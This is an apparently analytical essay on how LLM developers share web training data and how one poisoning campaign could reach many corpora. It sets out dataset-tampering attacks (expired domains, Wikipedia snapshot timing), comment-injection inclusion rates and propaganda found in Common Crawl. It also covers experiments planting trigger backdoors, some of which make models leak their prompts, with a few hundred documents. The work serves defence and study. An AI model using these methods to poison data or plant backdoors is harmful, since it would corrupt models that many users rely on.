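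The most informative statement from a leading developer is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers its flagship closed model. The entry for large public datasets is one sentence: "The training data for GPT-6 Astra includes text from Common Crawl." OpenAI says it also used data from its own crawler, GPTBot, from partners and from users, along with synthetic data, and that the text totaled more than 10 trillion tokens. It doesn't say which of Common Crawl's crawls it used, how it filtered them or what share of the training text they supplied. Where the summary's template asks for domain names, OpenAI gives categories such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals".

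At least one leading closed model therefore learned from the same archive as FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3. OpenAI named no dataset in the Californian documents but named Common Crawl in response to the European template's question about large public datasets, so a developer's failure to mention Common Crawl in the Californian documents is poor evidence that it doesn't use the archive.

In its document for Californians, OpenAI says it began collecting data in "approximately 2018", but in its European summary it dates its crawled data from about March 2013. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Some of the pages may have come from an older archive, or the dates may refer to when people published them.

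Other summaries leave similar gaps. Google (2026) describes Gemini's pretraining data as including "publicly-available web-documents", code, images, audio and video. Its summary for Gemma 4, an open-weight model, is no more detailed. In it, Google says it used its own crawlers and describes the relevant domains as websites "across educational, government, legal, and research sectors". OpenAI used the same wording for its smaller public datasets in its *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* and the Astra summary, so a reader can't tell whether the data changed.

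The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has been grading these documents. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and that the lab could not work out which pages a model had trained on by looking up the corresponding crawl. The lab's running list of grades, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 16 more summaries as under evaluation, including Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5.

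*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the EU summary's stated purpose is to make training data more transparent and to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. Nobody designed it to reveal shared weaknesses, which is part of the problem. A newspaper may only need to know whether a company crawled its site, but estimating how much training data two models share would require the crawl dates, the filters and preferably a list of pages.

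The table sets out the best-documented cases.

| Model | Date | Release | What is known about its web text | Sharing this establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Closed | Over 80 percent of tokens from Common Crawl | Same archive as most later models |
| First Llama | 2023 | Weights released | At least two thirds from Common Crawl, in two filtered versions | Same archive |
| OLMoE and OLMo 2 | 2024 and 2025 | Open-data | About 95 percent of tokens from DCLM-Baseline | Same derived corpus |
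| Olmo 3 | 2025 | Open-data | About 76 percent of training tokens from Common Crawl, some of it as DCLM's extracted text | Same archive, with similar filters |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Closed | Common Crawl and GPTBot; amounts, crawl dates and filters undisclosed | Same archive, to an unknown extent |
| Gemini | 2026 | Closed | "Publicly-available web-documents" | Same web at least |

### Measured overlap between corpora

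Outsiders can't compare corpora that companies keep secret, but they have compared public ones. Some of the clearest results are for languages other than English.

*FinGPT* (2023), a paper on Finnish language models, compares two Finnish corpora that both come from Common Crawl. One is the Finnish part of mC4, a multilingual relative of C4, and the other is CC-Fi, which the FinGPT team made from different crawls with different extraction and filtering. The team found 65 percent of mC4's Finnish web addresses in CC-Fi, but only 29 percent of CC-Fi's addresses in mC4. These figures imply that CC-Fi had about 2.2 times as many addresses, and that about a quarter of all distinct addresses were in both corpora. The team also compared the text extracted from 100,000 of the shared addresses and found it very similar but not identical.

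Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, pooled seven Arabic corpora and looked for near-duplicate documents. They used the same MinHash settings as FineWeb, but counted matches as duplicates only if their estimated overlap was at least 0.8. Removing the duplicates shrank the pool by 41 percent, from 301 billion tokens to 178 billion. Turkish corpora shrank by 45 percent and Hindi corpora by 42 percent.

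Those reductions can include pages that one corpus contained twice, so they aren't a pure measure of sharing. But Alrashed and Orabona also report how much distinct Arabic text was in exactly two corpora (28.9 billion tokens), three (16.4 billion), four (7.1 billion) and five (1.3 billion), with a negligible amount in six. Counting each of these once for every corpus that has it gives

(2 × 28.9 + 3 × 16.4 + 4 × 7.1 + 5 × 1.3) / 300.9 ≈ 0.47.

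Nearly half of the tokens in the pool come from documents that have a near-copy in at least one other corpus. The share is about 53 percent for Turkish and 58 percent for Hindi.

Some of this overlap comes from one corpus reusing another's text rather than from independent filters selecting the same pages. CulturaX, one of the seven Arabic corpora, incorporates mC4, which probably explains part of the 9 billion tokens it shares with the corpus Alrashed and Orabona call C4. Reuse matters for predicting whether a new corpus with its own filters would overlap as much, but it hardly affects the risk of common failure, since a copied page can do as much damage as one that two teams selected separately.

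One Arabic corpus suggests that teams filtering Common Crawl may not all keep the same pages. After deduplication across corpora, ArabicWeb24 kept 94 percent of its documents, while the Arabic part of FineWeb-2, Hugging Face's multilingual successor to FineWeb, kept 56 percent. Alrashed and Orabona infer that ArabicWeb24's filters found good Common Crawl pages that other teams usually discard. ArabicWeb24 also produced the best model of any single corpus they tested, so its unusual filtering didn't seem to hurt quality. However, the 94 percent may overstate how distinctive the corpus is, because they kept whichever document in each group of duplicates their program had processed first, which favors corpora processed early.

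Alrashed and Orabona propose using the overlap to select better training text, arguing that a document is probably good if several teams with different filters all kept it. Models trained only on documents found in at least two Arabic corpora scored 0.161 on their tests, compared with 0.154 for ArabicWeb24 alone. If other developers adopted this method, their corpora would become more alike, because it favours text that is already in more than one corpus. It would also count a planted page's presence in two corpora as evidence that the page is good.

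For English, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that half of the unique documents in RedPajama, a large open training dataset, originated in C4. RedPajama has 2.5 times as many documents as C4, but a developer who chose it over C4 would still have trained on much of C4. None of these comparisons includes DCLM or Dolma 3, so they are only a rough guide to today's largest English corpora.

Corpora can also resemble each other without containing the same documents. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as types of animal or activity, appeared in four datasets of captioned images, which developers use to train models that recognise or generate pictures. The concepts came from 27 standard tests, and the datasets ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. The frequencies correlated strongly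 between any two of the datasets, with coefficients from 0.63 to 0.97. LAION-400M and YFCC-15M had a coefficient of 0.76, although the first comes from Common Crawl and the second from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

This could make models fail on the same things, because Udandarao and colleagues also found that performance depends on frequency in a regular way. If f is the number of times a concept appears in the training data, then roughly

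accuracy = a + b log₁₀ f,

where a and b are constants for a given kind of model and test. Every tenfold increase in frequency adds the same amount, b. Suppose a second dataset contains every concept 100 times as often as the first. Accuracy then rises by 2b on all of them, but the concepts that were hardest for the first model are still the hardest for the second. More data of the same composition improves both models without making their weaknesses any different.

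Udandarao and colleagues then collected test pictures of 290 concepts that were rare in all the datasets, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They tested 40 models, some of which were trained on private datasets, including one of OpenAI's. Accuracy was as much as 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, a standard image test, though larger models seemed to be closing the gap. The private datasets may well lack the same concepts as the public ones, but some concepts, such as species of small snake, may also be hard to tell apart however many pictures a model has seen. The result is the most direct evidence here that separately collected web data can have the same gaps, though it covers only images, and text corpora could behave differently.

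### Private crawlers, licensed text, synthetic data and blocked sites

Baack reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and more recently OpenAI have their own crawlers, while almost every other developer that discloses its data appears to use Common Crawl. A private crawler removes a common source only if the company also stops using Common Crawl, and OpenAI still used it for GPT-6 Astra. A company that stopped would no longer be affected by Common Crawl's choice of pages, but it would still collect from the same web. Outsiders can't search a private crawl, so they couldn't see any remaining overlap with other developers' data.

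Licensed text can be a separate source, since OpenAI says its partnerships may cover archives that aren't public. But a publisher can sell the same archive to several companies, so whether the text is unique to one developer depends on the contract. If licensed text makes up a fifth of a model's tokens, it dilutes planted web text to four fifths of its previous share but doesn't remove it.

Developers can avoid the shared web archive by training on corpora of openly licensed text, but those who want tens of trillions of tokens will find it hard to do without the web. *Common Corpus* puts the training data of DeepSeek v3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 at between 14 and 36 trillion tokens, while all the academic PDFs in Dolma 3's pool come to less than 1 trillion.

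Synthetic data comes from models that learned from the web, so it is not independent of web data even though no crawler collected it. OpenAI generated some of Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and some with unnamed third-party models. Any falsehood those models learned from Common Crawl could reach Astra in new wording that a search for duplicates would miss. In a test by Graf and colleagues, about two thirds of the claims planted to change a model's beliefs survived synthetic rewriting. Synthetic text may therefore hide a common source more than it removes one, and the third-party models could link companies in the same way as distillation.

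Blocking a crawler affects each corpus differently. A site that blocks CCBot is left out of future crawls, but copies from earlier years stay in the archive unless the owner has them removed, as the New York Times asked Common Crawl to do. They also stay in any corpus built before the removal. OpenAI says it takes steps to apply sites' instructions for GPTBot to public web datasets as well as to its own crawling. A site that blocks GPTBot but allows CCBot could therefore be missing from Astra's training data and present in FineWeb, which would make the two datasets less alike.

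A site that blocks all crawlers stops being a common source, but the remaining sites then make up a larger share of every corpus. This might not be an improvement, because publishers who want payment for careful work have a reason to block crawlers, while people who hope to influence what models learn want to be crawled.

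## Whether one poisoning campaign can enter many corpora

An attacker who wants to reach several developers can tamper with a dataset they all copy, or scatter text across many websites and hope that some of it gets past each developer's filters. Tampering can be cheap and precise, but it only works on datasets published in certain ways. Scattering text could affect almost any web corpus, though each attempt is very likely to fail.

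### Tampering with a shared dataset

Most early studies of data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways an attacker could gain that ability.

Split-view poisoning exploits image datasets that contain only links and captions. The publisher doesn't distribute the pictures because of cost, privacy and copyright, so each user downloads them from the original sites, perhaps years later. By then some of the sites' domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can replace the picture the publisher collected with a different one at the same address.

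Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten such datasets in 2022 and checked what the expired ones would cost. They estimate that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images, and in their test 1,000 altered images were enough to make a model mislabel a chosen image in 60 percent of cases. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images for under $1,000.

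To find out how many people such an attack would reach, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no pictures and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. One purchase could therefore have affected many otherwise unconnected users, but not anyone who downloaded the dataset before the purchase. As a result, two models nominally trained on the same dataset may have been trained on different pictures.

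Frontrunning poisoning exploits Wikipedia's snapshots. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and instead publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. Wikipedia copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could insert a falsehood into an article shortly before it is copied. The snapshot will still contain the falsehood even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimate that 6.5 percent of such edits to the English Wikipedia would have ended up in a snapshot. Of the 35 other language editions they checked, 22 were more vulnerable, with rates of up to 25.3 percent. They expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker's success rate far below these figures.

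A poisoned Wikipedia snapshot would be close to a pure common-mode failure. Developers who want Wikipedia's text generally take it from a snapshot, so a malicious edit captured in one snapshot would reach all the developers who used it, even if their web data differed.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the split-view attack. In the two datasets they checked, one domain fitted the pattern of such an attack, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

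Dataset publishers have fixed part of the problem. By 2024, six datasets came with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that stops matching if the file changes, and the most popular download tool could reject images that failed the check. But the check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, so users can choose whether to apply it. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had no hashes at all. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in the snapshots, but the paper does not report any change to the procedure.

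The split-view attack doesn't work on corpora such as FineWeb and DCLM, which distribute the text itself, so everyone gets the same copy. Hashes wouldn't make these corpora much safer, because a hash can confirm that a user has the text the publisher collected, but not that the text hadn't already been poisoned. Carlini and colleagues consider Common Crawl harder to protect than Wikipedia because it has no trusted earlier version to compare pages with and no moderators to catch bad edits.

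### The chance that a comment reaches a training corpus

Graf and colleagues studied the other approach, in which an attacker adds text to many sites that belong to other people. They concentrated on reader comments and named their method HALFLIFE. It estimates the inclusion rate as a product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous steps succeeded:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered).

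- **Injectable.** Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent of them.
- **Captured.** They replaced the comments in their stored copies with short questions and answers, about 38 words each, and extracted the text with resiliparse. The planted text survived in 71.9 percent of cases.
- **Not filtered.** They then ran the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters. The hand-written rules kept 28.8 percent, the English-language filters kept 40.4 percent of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1 percent of what remained. Multiplying these gives 5.5 percent.

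The overall estimate is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13 percent. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent instead, a difference too small to matter.

The filters' decisions seem to depend mostly on the page around the comment. Pages passed 7.2 percent of the time with their original comments and 5.5 percent with planted ones, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but this did not significantly improve survival. An attacker may therefore find it hard to improve the odds by careful wording. But a filter that scores whole pages will let through a false claim under a good article.

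The 0.13 percent is an average over all crawled pages, most of which have no comments. Among pages with comments, the rate is about 4 percent. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which was enough to create a backdoor in an earlier experiment. They think an attacker could do this with automated commenting.

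The estimate is probably too high, for several reasons. One is that a page that displays comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues report that about 23 percent of pages with comments had a form that allowed posting without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the overall rate would fall to about 0.03 percent, and 250 documents would take roughly 820,000 attempts. This adjustment is rough because the appendix seems to describe a different sample of pages.

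Graf and colleagues also did not test live websites. For ethical reasons, they posted comments only to copies on their own machines, so their estimate doesn't account for spam protection or moderators who delete comments before a crawler arrives. They sampled pages that were already in a crawl, but an attacker would have to wait for the crawler to return, which may take a long time for many pages.

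Graf and colleagues measured the survival rate only in the Dolma 3 pipeline, and other developers' rates could be higher or lower. A developer whose extraction tool removed all comments would have a rate near zero for this attack. FineWeb uses a different extraction tool and has no quality classifier like Dolma 3's, so its rate could be quite different.

Graf and colleagues argue that 0.13 percent is not negligible because all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. But the 0.13 percent is a share of crawled pages, and an attacker would have to try every one of the about 2.1 billion pages in a crawl to poison that share, some 2.8 million pages. The comparison mainly indicates how much space comments offer relative to Wikipedia.

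### Why advertisements fail as a route

Buying advertisements may be an easier way to put text on other people's websites, because advertising networks sell space on a huge number of pages and site owners don't approve each advertisement. But because Common Crawl doesn't run JavaScript, none of the more than one million advertising slots that Graf and colleagues examined in it contained a text advertisement, and 93 percent were empty placeholders.

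They then revisited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that opens them in a real browser. Most of the slots now filled, but 76 percent of them loaded the advertisement inside a frame from another site, and browsers prevent the surrounding page from reading such a frame's contents. Another 5.6 percent had readable text, but all of it was Google's suggested search topics or stray code rather than text from an advertiser. A private crawler that runs JavaScript would therefore load the advertisements without collecting their words.

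Almost all developers share this protection, which nobody designed with language models in mind. If advertising networks started putting plain text directly into pages, many corpora might be exposed at once.

### One text in two corpora

HALFLIFE's figures also allow a rough estimate of how often a single planted text would reach two developers, assuming that both have Dolma 3's survival rates. The estimate is only illustrative, because nobody seems to have traced the same planted text through two companies' pipelines.

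| What the two developers share | Calculation | Chance per thousand insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither crawls nor filters | (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055)² | 0.0018 |
| The crawl and the extracted text, with independent filters | 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055² | 0.074 |
| The crawl, the extracted text and the filters | 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 | 1.3 |

Sharing the crawl makes the text about 41 times as likely to enter both corpora, and sharing the filters as well makes it another 18 times as likely.

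The lowest of these figures is too low for a comment on one particular page. The page either has a comment section or it doesn't, whoever crawls it, so the 3.4 percent should count only once. This gives

0.034 × (0.719 × 0.055)² ≈ 0.000053,

or 0.053 per thousand, which is not much less than the figure for a shared crawl. But this calculation still leaves out whether each crawler visits the page at all. Two private crawlers that choose pages independently will seldom both visit it, whereas developers who share a crawl either all have it or all lack it. That is probably the main way in which separate crawling protects against a single planted text.

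Real filters are neither independent nor identical. Suppose that the second developer's filters keep a fraction r of the pages that the first developer's filters keep. The chance of reaching both corpora from a shared crawl is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 × r.

Independent filters correspond to r = 0.055 and identical ones to r = 1. If r were 0.5, the result would be about 0.67 per thousand, or nine times the figure for independent filters. No one has measured r for planted comments, but it is probably well above 0.055 for many pairs of corpora, because the filters assess the host page and most developers want similar pages. The similarity between DCLM's and Dolma 3's classifiers suggests this shared preference.

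### Many texts in many corpora

A poisoning campaign doesn't need the same text to reach every corpus. If an attacker spreads many versions of a claim across the web, one developer may collect some of them and a second developer others, and both models will still learn from the campaign. The calculation for a single text therefore overstates how much separate pipelines protect against a campaign.

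If the attacker makes N attempts and corpus j has an inclusion rate of p_j, then on average N × p_j texts will enter that corpus. With a million attempts and a rate of 0.13 percent, each of two corpora would receive about 1,340 texts. Each model would be exposed to that same amount of poison whether the pipelines were unrelated, in which case the corpora would have only about two of those texts in common, or identical, in which case they would share all of them.

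To get an average of at least n texts into each of k corpora, the attacker needs

N ≥ n / min(p₁, …, p_k),

so the corpus with the lowest inclusion rate decides how far the campaign reaches. Take three corpora with rates of 0.13, 0.03 and 0.005 percent. Getting 250 texts into the first takes about 190,000 attempts, but getting 250 into all three takes 5 million, because only one attempt in 20,000 gets into the third. By then the first corpus would contain around 6,700.

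This weakens the case for relying on several vendors. Differences between their filters matter a lot for a single false page, such as a hoax article, but much less for a campaign with a million pages. Protection against a large campaign depends mainly on how small a share of its pages enters the developer's own training data, and a rival's different filter doesn't lower that share.

However, the formula assumes that each text passes or fails more or less separately. A developer who notices a campaign can block its domains or remove every page that repeats its wording, which would cut the inclusion rate to almost nothing. Suppose five developers each have a 50 percent chance of noticing. If they investigate independently, the chance that all five miss the campaign is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. If they all use the same blocklist, that chance is 50 percent. But the shared blocklist also protects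 everyone half the time, whereas five independent developers will almost always include at least one who misses the campaign.

Developers filter web data differently. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, reports that its team filtered Russian-language data to remove state propaganda. The team points to the French government agency VIGINUM, which in February 2024 exposed more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. The team also removed or selected material by topic, because Russian law suppresses some views and leaves the state's position overrepresented on Russian websites. A campaign that succeeds against a developer with ordinary quality filters could fail against this one.

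According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta filtered Llama 3's training data by removing any line that appeared more than six times in a group of 30 million documents. This filter would remove most copies of a slogan that an attacker pasted onto thousands of pages, but probably not thousands of differently worded versions.

### Known propaganda in Common Crawl and FineWeb

*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examines real propaganda from several Russian and Chinese operations. One is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items. DFRLab is almost certain that the network is meant to influence language models.

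By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's robots.txt file and sitemap, which make it easy for crawlers to find every page. DFRLab also suggests that Common Crawl's software had started to rank the site more highly. The site was growing even faster than the number of archived pages.

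Forty thousand pages is about 0.002 percent of the pages in a single monthly crawl. They would bias a model's general view of the world only slightly, but they could matter for a subject few other people write about. DFRLab claims that so much propaganda will almost certainly skew future models' answers on Russian foreign policy. A count of archived pages can't establish that, because nobody has shown how many of these pages get past developers' filters or how they affect a model.

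The dates also limit which corpora the network could have reached. DCLM-Baseline uses crawls from before 2023, and the English Pravda site began publishing in 2023, so the corpus should contain nothing from it. Dolma 3 stops at the end of 2024 and can include only the pages that Common Crawl had collected by then, probably a small part of the 40,000. The version of FineWeb that runs to mid-2025 could include more of them. A campaign may therefore miss the corpora that already exist when it begins but reach several of their successors.

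Openly state-run media have supplied far more text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb for pages from outlets in a database of state media. They found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state-controlled outlets, about 200 times the number of Pravda pages that DFRLab found in the raw archive. These pages had already passed FineWeb's filters. Some are repeats, because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl. Across FineWeb and its multilingual version, removing the repeats would cut the total for all countries from 118 million articles to 58 million.

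State media from all countries made up only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of English pages in each crawl. Outlets whose governments control their editorial content supplied 39 percent of these state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Li, Haider and colleagues think this share rose sharply after 2024 because independent public broadcasters began to block crawlers. The size of the rise depends partly on classification, since the database moved the broadcasters under the US Agency for Global Media from independent to controlled in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33 to 82 percent. Developers who collect only what sites allow may all be losing the same independent sources while keeping the same controlled ones.

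The proportions are much larger in some other languages. State media supplied 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages in the multilingual corpus and 7.8 percent of Belarusian ones. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in Chinese. According to an account of the work in Good Authority, a typical training set based on Common Crawl contained 41 times as much state-produced news as Chinese Wikipedia. When a language has little web text, a campaign needs far fewer pages to make up a noticeable share of that language's text in any corpus, and developers have fewer other sources to dilute it.

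It would be odd to call all of this poisoning, since a state news agency writes mostly for human readers and would publish the same articles if language models didn't exist. But this shows that a well-funded publisher can get millions of pages past the filters of a widely used corpus without posting comments on other sites.

DFRLab also found an operation whose pages contributed almost nothing. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, runs websites that load their articles with JavaScript. Common Crawl had archived many of these pages, but the ones DFRLab checked contained no article text. Advertisements fail for the same reason, and redesigning the websites would remove the obstacle.

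### How an RT article may have reached Llama

DFRLab tested whether archived propaganda had entered Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open-weight model from Meta that had not gone through post-training and had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. DFRLab gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text.

The model reproduced a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. The article repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times during 2023, which DFRLab considers the likely reason the model could reproduce it.

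The result is good evidence that the article's text was in Llama's training data, but weaker evidence that it came from Common Crawl. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta kept only the latest version of the page at each web address, then removed near-duplicate documents across the whole dataset, which should have reduced those 17 copies to one. A passage usually has to appear several times in the training data before a model can recite it, although a very large model may need fewer repetitions. Meta's description of its web data also doesn't name Common Crawl, and the company has its own crawler.

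Other copies on the web could explain the result better. Blogs and forums may have quoted long passages from the article, with enough other text around them that the pages didn't count as near-duplicates. If so, the number of captures in Common Crawl mostly reflected how prominent the article was, and the text could have reached Meta without the archive. A developer with a private crawl would then have been exposed too.

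Another DFRLab result fits this explanation. Llama reproduced, almost verbatim, a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. Glassbridge sites circulated such press releases in plain HTML, which Common Crawl can read. But companies send out press releases so that many sites will republish them, so the text could have reached Meta in many other ways.

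DFRLab then tried articles from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a Russian operation called Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. DFRLab concludes that text in the archive doesn't always end up in a model. That is surely right, because developers discard so much of it, but the test can't show that Meta excluded the site. Llama might have trained on each article once and learned something from it without being able to recite it.

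These are a few hand-picked texts in one fairly old model, so we can't estimate a rate from them. A better test would use an open-data model, whose corpus researchers can search. They could pick several hundred propaganda articles, count the copies of each in the corpus and in Common Crawl, and see which count better predicts whether the model can complete the article. They could also check whether the model ever reproduces articles that Common Crawl captured many times but that have no copies elsewhere.

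DFRLab's summary that LLM training data "has already been compromised" is therefore fair for RT and CGTN, at least for this model. DFRLab has not yet shown the same for Pravda. Most Pravda articles appeared after December 2023, and DFRLab acknowledges that it could not properly test whether models had memorised them.

### Training data and live web search

Much of the concern about Pravda comes from what chatbots tell people. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so they can repeat a Pravda story that was never in their training data. DFRLab notes that earlier investigations showed Russian propaganda reaching chatbots through search results. Those investigations came from the American Sunlight Project, DFRLab itself working with CheckFirst, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

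An audit that counts how often a chatbot repeats false claims measures users' exposure to them, not their source. Several checks could help show whether the claims came from training data or search. If a story appeared after the model's training data ended, the chatbot must have got it from search or from the question. If the chatbot links to a Pravda page, search is the obvious explanation, although the model might have been prone to repeating the claim anyway. Asking the same question with search off is more informative, particularly if researchers can test the base model.

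An audit's results also depend on which questions it asks. When an auditor asks about an obscure claim, the search may return Pravda pages because hardly anyone else has written about it. Someone with a more general question about the war might never see one. A high rate of false answers in such an audit could therefore come from gaps in reporting, and wouldn't show that the network had influenced the model's training or that ordinary users often encounter its claims. The same gaps would make training data more vulnerable, since little in it would contradict a planted claim.

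In a retrieval experiment, Li, Haider and colleagues showed that search results can change a model's answers even when the model stays the same. They asked four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries involved, and gave the models different documents. When the documents came from one country's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was largest for English-language articles, which governments mostly aim at foreign readers.

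Li, Haider and colleagues also compared the models' English answers with Wikipedia's account of who controls each territory. Giving the models Wikipedia articles improved agreement in 7 of 8 settings, which isn't surprising because the comparison also used Wikipedia. Giving them state media reduced agreement in 8 of 16 settings and improved it in 2. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024, and the researchers say newer ones still need testing.

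If several chatbots repeat the same Pravda claim in the same week, that is poor evidence that they share training data, because they may all have found the claim through web search, possibly using the same search index. Relying on the same search results is also a common-mode failure, but a developer can stop it by blocking the domain from those results. That would not remove what a model has already learned from the text in training.

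The two routes still overlap, because crawlers can usually archive the pages that search engines can read. Pravda's pages could influence today's chatbots through search and later ones through training. The evidence for search is stronger so far, partly because researchers can see the links a chatbot gives but can't see most companies' training data.

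## Whether planted text changes the trained model

Planted text can get into a corpus without affecting the model. A few hundred documents may be too few among billions to matter, or post-training may overwrite what the model learned from them. To test whether planted text has an effect, researchers train models from scratch on text they have poisoned and compare them with models trained on clean text. Because pretraining is expensive, these models are much smaller than the ones leading companies sell.

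### Four behaviours at a poison rate of 0.1 percent

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the first experiments to follow poisoned text from pretraining through post-training, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, of which 0.1 percent (100 million) were poison. They then post-trained each model on clean data, first on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They counted an attack as persistent if it still had a measurable effect after post-training, compared with a model trained on clean text.

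They planted four behaviours, each in separate models.

- Some models learned to produce gibberish when they saw a trigger. This persisted. After post-training, they did it for up to 100 percent of prompts with the trigger, and behaved normally without it.
- Others learned to repeat their prompt after a trigger, which could expose a company's private instructions. This persisted too. In all but the smallest model, the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a handcrafted attack extracted from a clean model.
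- A third group saw examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests after a trigger. These models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones.
- The last group learned to prefer one product to another, or to get a factual comparison wrong, without any trigger. After post-training, they still leaned towards the planted answers.

Zhang and colleagues found that the models couldn't reliably comply with harmful requests even before safety training, because they hadn't learned to answer such requests coherently. The third result therefore isn't evidence that safety training works against poison. A more capable model might learn the behaviour from the same text.

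Zhang and colleagues also tried lower poison rates, but only for gibberish. A rate of 0.01 percent worked about as well as 0.1 percent, and the effect was still clear at 0.001 percent, or one million tokens. The experiment doesn't show that a planted belief would persist at 0.001 percent, though people sometimes quote that figure as if it applied to poisoning in general.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors in a one-billion-parameter model, during a pretraining run that also included other experiments. As in the earlier work, the model behaved much like a clean one without the trigger. The test came before any safety training, so it doesn't show whether the backdoors would survive that training.

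Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. A poisoning rate of 0.001 percent therefore always meant the same amount of poison, so the experiments couldn't show whether the effect depended on the amount of poison or on its share of the training data.

### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. In each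 case, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured it using perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 100 means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 100 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

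With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training text was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 percent.

The same documents made up 0.0035 percent of the 600-million-parameter model's training text, a share about 22 times as large, but the attack worked about equally well.

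Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. But for each of the two smaller models, the attack worked about as well when the amount of clean text varied fourfold and model size stayed the same, which suggests that size alone does not explain the finding.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another behaviour, in which a trigger makes the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a point halfway through. Poison rates ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent, but models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often. The main exception was that models needed more poisoned examples when many arrived in the same training batch. They suspect that a model has to learn from poison over a certain number of separate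 updates.

Corpus size is one of the plainest differences between a leading closed model and a small open one, so it matters whether the effect of planted text depends on the number of planted documents or on their share of the corpus. Suppose a campaign gets 300 long documents into a small developer's corpus and 300 into a corpus 20 times as large. If the effect depends on share, the planted share in the larger corpus is a twentieth as large, and the model trained on it might be unaffected. If the effect depends on number, both models are at similar risk. The model trained on the larger corpus may even be at greater risk, because a developer who keeps more of the web will probably keep more of the campaign's documents.

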